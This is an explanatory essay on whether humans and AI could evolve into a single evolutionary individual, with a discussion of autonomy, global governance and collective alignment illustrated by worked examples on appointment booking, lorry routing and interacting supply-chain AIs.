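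The least demanding possibility is AI that persists without reproducing. Present language models broadly fit this description. Developers retrain them, keep the improvements and release new versions, so the systems change cumulatively. But they don't form a population of human–AI composites, each a potential unit of selection made up of people and AI systems. Such AI could still change which people have more children, much as farming did, but this does not make a new individual. Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only together with a particular AI system.

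In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence between humans and AI could produce such an individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports their observation that AI already influences people's choice of partner, career opportunities and access to education, and that people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". In such an individual, people would reproduce and supply energy, while AI would handle the information.

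These trends, like the two-way connections in Schneider's argument, are signs of dependence but not of heredity. Someone can rely on a navigation app to get around without passing it on to their children, who will probably use a different one.

AI could also reproduce and evolve in lineages of its own, as programs called digital organisms already do in computer experiments, and these lineages could form partnerships with people. Because each partner would reproduce separately, their interests could conflict, and they would need some way to punish or avoid bad partners. Language models that anyone can download come closer to this than models that stay on a company's servers. Developers modify them and release the results, so popular models have many descendants that resemble them. But people choose the changes and make the copies, and no line of models has descended alongside a particular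 line of people.

The remaining possibility is AI that children inherit from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest way for something a lineage has made to become part of a new individual. Person and AI could then vary, reproduce and inherit traits as one unit, without any change to human genes.

### An assistant inherited from a parent

Rainey's 2023 example is a society whose laws require everyone to have a personal AI device and to pass its contents on to their children. A composite of one person and one assistant could then evolve as follows:

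1. Each assistant learns from its user, so the composites come to differ. One assistant might encourage its user to save money, and another to take risks.
2. When someone has a child, the parents copy their assistant onto a new device for the child. The composite has now reproduced.
3. The child inherits the parents' genes as well as what the assistant learned from them, so the new composite resembles the old one.
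4. If some combinations of person and assistant lead to more surviving children, those combinations become more common.
5. Over many generations, selection favours people and assistants that work well together, until people can hardly manage without an assistant and the law is no longer necessary.

The first four steps produce a Darwinian population, but the transition isn't complete until the fifth, because at first a person without an assistant can still have children.

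Parts of this already happen when parents hand down phones with their apps and share subscriptions with their children. But selection across human generations is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all mothers use assistant A and have 2.2 children on average, while the other half use assistant B and have 1.8. If every child inherits the mother's assistant, 55% of the next generation will have A. After ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years, 88% will have it.

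Developers replace their models far more often than that. If a company gives everyone the same new assistant, the variation disappears, and if children switch to another company's assistant, the heredity disappears too. The parents' influence would have to survive every change of model, perhaps as stored records or instructions about how to give advice. Rainey applies a similarly strict standard to the microbes that live in the human body. People and their microbes would evolve as one unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers.

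He also asks whether one parent or both should pass on the assistant. One would probably work better, judging by mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures. If offspring inherited mitochondria from both parents, conflict between the two sets would probably harm the offspring.

Parents can also pass on ordinary tools, such as hammers, and Rainey accepts that much of his reasoning applies to tools in general. He considers AI especially important because it learns from its user and responds at once, which would let person and machine adapt to each other quickly. But an assistant that keeps adapting to the child may soon lose what it learned from the parent, which could weaken heredity.

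### A firm that people can copy

Firms could reproduce much faster than families do. At present, firms vary and compete but rarely leave offspring, because training people and passing on a way of working take a lot of time and money. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could change this by storing a firm's routines, knowledge, and training and decision-making methods in a form that people can copy.

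A delivery company that runs on such a system could reproduce with heredity. Its owners could copy the AI to found a second company in another city, where it would train new staff to work in much the same way. Each company would then learn from its own customers and mistakes, so the two would begin to differ. Companies that earned enough money would found others, and the rest would leave no descendants. Over time, the market would select for inherited habits that help a company found successful copies.

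Schönfeldt develops this idea in a short abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. In these organisations, people and AI agents would work together like colleagues. Schönfeldt expects that, once the agents are good enough, such businesses could outperform those staffed only by people, and that a stronger division of labour would make their members more dependent on one another. The results are preliminary and theoretical, with no data on actual firms. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt in his 2026 paper for ideas about business structures, so the abstract is not independent support for Rainey.

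Restaurant chains already copy their manuals and training programmes into new branches. But a head office can change all the branches at once, and branches do not usually open branches of their own, so a chain is more like one growing firm. Copied firms would need enough independence to keep their own improvements and pass them on.

The employees are the harder problem, because the new company's AI descends from the old company's AI but its staff are hired from the general population. They can resign, and their children may work somewhere else. When a successful company makes more copies of its AI, its employees don't necessarily have more children. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, which could change working life a great deal without making those people part of a new biological individual. Firms could therefore become a Darwinian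 population even if humans and AI never merged into a single individual.

### What would count as evidence

Rainey wrote in 2023 that transitions between humans and AI were "imminently realizable". The 2026 paper is more cautious. It sets out how a transition could be recognised but does not predict that one will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). The institute announced a workshop on the subject in Plön, Germany, for November 2026, but no results from it seem to have been published yet.

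A separate group met in September 2026 to discuss whether the merging of organisms into new forms of life is a useful model for humans and AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* quotes one organiser, James Evans, who calls it "a promising way of thinking", but the group has yet to publish its position paper. Google paid for part of the meeting, and two of the four organisers work there.

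Passing the evolutionary test would not by itself give a composite a mind of its own. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats whether it has one as a further question.

ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* lists as an open question what evidence would show that a new system of inheritance or individuality is emerging. If children inherit AI assistants from their parents, researchers could check whether a child's assistant resembles the parents' assistants more than those of classmates, and whether the resemblance lasts when the underlying model changes. Researchers could also trace which companies began with a copy of another company's AI, and test whether inherited differences affect how many new companies they found.

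## What the idea implies for autonomy, governance and whom AI should serve

People could come to depend much more on one another and on AI even if no new evolutionary individual appears. Writers who compare society to an organism disagree about whether this dependence would make people more or less free. The dependence also raises the questions of who would govern such a society and whether AI should serve its individual users or everyone.

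### Whether integration makes people freer

Heylighen argues that the idea of a social organism counts against totalitarian states, although many people associate it with them. His main reason is the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A controller can keep a system on course only if it has at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance.

Suppose an organisation has ten departments, each of which can be in any of four situations. There are then 4¹⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. To cover them all, head office would need a separate plan for each combination, while a department that looks after itself needs only four plans. As long as the departments can act separately, head office does better to delegate.

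Heylighen gives the example of a hospital that hires a cleaning firm. The hospital decides which rooms need cleaning and to what standard, and the firm decides how to clean them. Heylighen calls this functional autonomy. Soviet planners gave the economy too little of it. They had to work out how many shoes the population needed, and they learned little about the effects of their orders. Heylighen adds that shared rules can increase freedom. Drivers can't choose which side of the road to use, but they can travel quickly and safely because everyone follows the same rule.

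Functional autonomy is a limited freedom, though, because the cleaners choose their methods but not their task. AI also weakens the case for delegating to people. A head office that uses AI to follow every department at once can respond to far more situations than before and can delegate decisions to software instead of staff.

Heylighen also relied on what he saw in 2007 as a continuing trend towards freedom and democracy. That trend has since reversed. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found in its 2025 report that declines outnumbered gains every year from 2006 to 2024. Internet use grew greatly over the same period, so connecting people better does not reliably bring political freedom.

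Rainey expects people to lose autonomy if humans and AI ever become one evolutionary individual. He explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the energy-producing mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the combined individual regardless of which partner came first.

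This warning applies only if selection acts on humans and AI together, which it does not do now. Rainey and Heylighen also mean different things by autonomy, so both could be right. A mitochondrion arguably has functional autonomy, since it produces energy without step-by-step instructions, but it cannot leave the cell or take up other work. Heylighen notes that people, unlike most cells, can still change their occupation.

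Other writers think people lost much of their independence long before AI. In 2014, the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall described agriculture as a major evolutionary transition. Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, argues that farming joined people into an "economic superorganism", though not a biological one. Foragers had the skills to support themselves. Grain farmers could store their crops but never knew how good the next harvest would be, so they grew as much as they could. The surplus fed more people, including specialists who did not farm, and the larger population needed still more grain. Ants and termites that farm fungi developed a similar system without anything like human culture, so Krall thinks the system has a momentum of its own.

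On this account, people can lose their independence without anyone taking it from them. Heylighen sees this as a gain, because people who have to find all their own food and shelter have little time for anything else.

Carmel predicts greater protection and tighter control, and suggests that both may result from society becoming more cohesive. The COVID-19 pandemic offers some support. Wilson and colleagues cite a comparison of 57 countries in which those with looser social norms had five times the cases and eight times the deaths of those with stricter ones. But these countries differ in many other ways, and the advantage of strict norms may not last beyond an emergency.

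To tell these views apart, researchers would need to measure what people can refuse as well as what they can choose. If Heylighen is right, people in closely integrated societies should find it easier to change jobs, move away and criticise those in power. If Carmel is right, safety and control should increase together. Krall's account implies that countries with very different cultures and governments will all find it hard to stop expanding their economies. Rainey's warning would become more pressing if people could no longer raise children without a particular AI system. Counting new regulations, as Carmel proposed, would not be enough to distinguish these views, because a speed limit and a ban on leaving the country would count equally.

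### Governing a planet without rivals

Tighter control does not ensure that a society acts for the common good. A united humanity would be a single group, so the between-group term in the Price equation would be zero. The remaining selection, within the group, would favour people, firms and countries that gain at others' expense. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, David Sloan Wilson (2024) names the general principle after George Williams: an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

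Wilson and colleagues propose deliberate selection for the planet's welfare, using a Toyota factory as their model. When a worker there reports a fault, staff test a remedy and check its effects on the whole plant before adopting it. Those who design the rules have to consider the whole system, but everyone else can respond to local concerns within those rules.

Countries already try different policies, so there is plenty of variation to select from. But a policy can benefit a country and harm the planet. If burning cheap coal makes one country richer, its neighbours have a reason to copy it. Someone would have to judge each policy by its effect on everyone and persuade countries to adopt the better ones, even if doing so left them worse off.

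For help with this, Wilson and colleagues turn to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied groups that share forests, pastures, fisheries and groundwater. Most economists expected such groups to overuse the resource unless it became private property or a government regulated it. Ostrom found that groups could manage it themselves if they followed eight principles. David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox later extended these to groups of all kinds:

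1. The group has a shared identity and purpose.
2. Members share the costs and benefits fairly.
3. Members take part in decisions that affect them.
4. The group checks that members do what they agreed to do.
5. Penalties start small and increase if the offence continues.
6. Members can settle conflicts quickly and fairly.
7. The group has the authority to run its own affairs.
8. The group follows the same principles in its dealings with other groups.

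Principles 2 to 6 make it harder for members to gain at the group's expense. In one survey, people answered questions about their workplace and another group they knew well. Groups that followed the principles more closely performed better, and on average workplaces did worse than other groups on all eight principles. But the same people rated both how closely a group followed the principles and how well it performed, and a successful group may find it easier to be fair.

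Deliberate selection also needs someone to choose the goal. In the poultry experiments, breeding from the most productive groups raised egg production by 160% in five generations. The breeder chose that goal from outside the flock. Nobody is outside humanity, so whoever defines the planet's welfare will have interests of their own. Aiming to raise incomes, for example, would favour different policies from aiming to preserve species. The third principle would give everyone a say, but no institution does this for 8 billion people.

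Enforcing the choice would be harder still. Members of a fishing village can see who takes too much and can often go to court if their own penalties fail. A powerful state can ignore a penalty or leave an agreement. Wilson and colleagues admit that social control may be harder on a global scale but consider it "not different in kind". At least one difference is important, because a badly run village can copy a better one and the planet has no other planet to copy. Krall questions whether culture can overcome the economy's tendency to expand.

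Letting countries and cities try different policies would reduce the danger, since a mistake in one place need not spread everywhere. Heylighen similarly argues that voters can replace a government that fails, whereas nobody can replace the global market. A world government would keep this advantage only if people could still vote it out.

### David Sloan Wilson on AI

Wilson's remarks on AI mostly apply his general theory. In *Evolving the New Economy*, a 2018 interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, he presents deliberate selection as a middle way between leaving society to the market and planning it from the centre. He thinks Amazon has taken this method "to new heights", partly by using AI. But he does not endorse the company's goal, arguing that pleasing customers is not enough and that a business should treat the whole Earth as its customer.

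In the interview, O'Reilly describes two projects by Carla Gomes's Institute for Computational Sustainability. One was helping a Brazilian power company decide which tributaries of the Amazon to dam. The other was helping California's water authority time the release of water to rice fields to suit both farmers and migrating birds. Both projects illustrate the most modest of the three claims about AI, in which people choose the goals and software helps them compare ways of reaching them.

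ProSocial World's *Evolving Prosocial AI, with Peter Fenton* (2025) introduces a conversation between Wilson and a venture capitalist. It describes AI as "a pivotal moment in human cultural evolution" and calls it unfortunate that most developers know little about modern evolutionary science. Wilson's podcast, This View of Life (2025), describes the conversation as exploring how variation, selection and replication could guide AI towards cooperation.

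Developers already produce different versions of a model, compare them and build on the best. Williams' rule suggests that much depends on how they compare them. If they keep the versions that individual users like most, they are acting much like a breeder who picks the best-laying hen in each group, and the result may be assistants that serve their users at everyone else's expense.

### Whom an assistant should serve

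Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Collective alignment means designing it to serve the interests or values of a group instead of a single user.

Suppose ten people need medical appointments, and each has an assistant that can reserve several so that its user can choose the best one later. When one assistant does this, its user gains 3 units of benefit, but fewer appointments are left, so each of the ten people, including the user, loses 0.5 units. The table shows the result for one user.

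| | Their assistant reserves extra appointments | Their assistant does not |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine do | +2.5 | 0 |
| All of the other nine do | −2 | −4.5 |

Each user is 2.5 better off if their assistant reserves the extra appointments, whatever the others do. But if all ten assistants do this, everyone loses 2, even though each assistant has done what its user wanted.

An assistant that counted everyone's costs would not make the extra reservations, because they gain 3 at a total cost of 5. But if the other nine kept making them, its user would lose 4.5 instead of 2 and have good reason to switch to a more selfish assistant. Competition between assistants would therefore undermine the cooperative design, as Williams' rule predicts. A limit on all ten would solve the problem, as would a charge of more than 2.5 for making extra reservations.

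An AI that maximises the group's total benefit can also fail by letting small gains to many people outweigh a large loss to one. Suppose a town uses one to plan lorry routes, and it proposes moving all the traffic to one person's street. Nine residents each gain 1 unit of benefit and the tenth loses 8, so the total rises by 1 and the AI accepts the plan. A majority vote would not protect the tenth resident either, since the other nine would vote in favour.

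The nine could compensate the tenth in full by paying about 0.89 each and still come out slightly ahead. An AI that considers only the total has no reason to require that compensation, and money can't make up for some losses, such as serious damage to someone's health. As a moral guide, selection between groups has the same defect, because it can favour whatever helps the group succeed, however much some members suffer. This is the danger behind Edward Wilson's warning about giant ants.

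Designers could forbid the AI from imposing certain harms on anyone, or let people veto them. But if everyone could veto even small losses, the group could do very little. Someone still has to decide which interests deserve this protection.

### When separately aligned systems combine

Good rules for each system may not be enough. Schneider worries that rival companies' systems could combine into something nobody controls. She calls this the "megasystem control problem", and it could arise even if each company has aligned its own service.

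For example, a supermarket's AI might detect a late delivery of rice and order extra to keep the shelves full. The wholesaler's AI detects the higher demand and raises the price. Other supermarkets' systems take the higher price as a sign of shortage and order more too, until there really is a shortage. Unlike the assistants that reserve appointments, these systems might all be trying to serve the public, but the way they react to one another causes harm.

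Testing each service separately would not reveal this. Fifty services can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Wilson and colleagues point out that engineers can't perfect a complex system by perfecting each part, so they build prototypes and simulations of the whole. Managers within one company can also adjust the goals of teams that get in each other's way, as O'Reilly says Amazon does, but rival companies have no common manager to do this.

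A regulator could monitor the combined system and slow it down when necessary. Heylighen mentions similar proposals for financial markets, such as limits on computerised trading and a tax on international capital movements. Schneider shows that separately aligned systems could go wrong together, but not how likely this is or how much efficiency would be worth giving up to prevent it.

### Asking a group what it wants

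Researchers have begun to test ways of aligning AI with groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to mediate. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a social or political question, and the model drafted statements that it predicted they would support. The members then criticised a draft, and the model revised it. The 5,734 participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators.

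This method gives individuals some protection. The model predicts how each member will rank the drafts, and members who disagree can object before it writes the final version. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But the groups only had to agree on a statement, so nobody faced a loss like the tenth resident's.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models are supposed to act. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they did not. This gave the public some influence but individuals little protection, because OpenAI decided which changes to adopt and no participant could veto an answer that would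 harm them.
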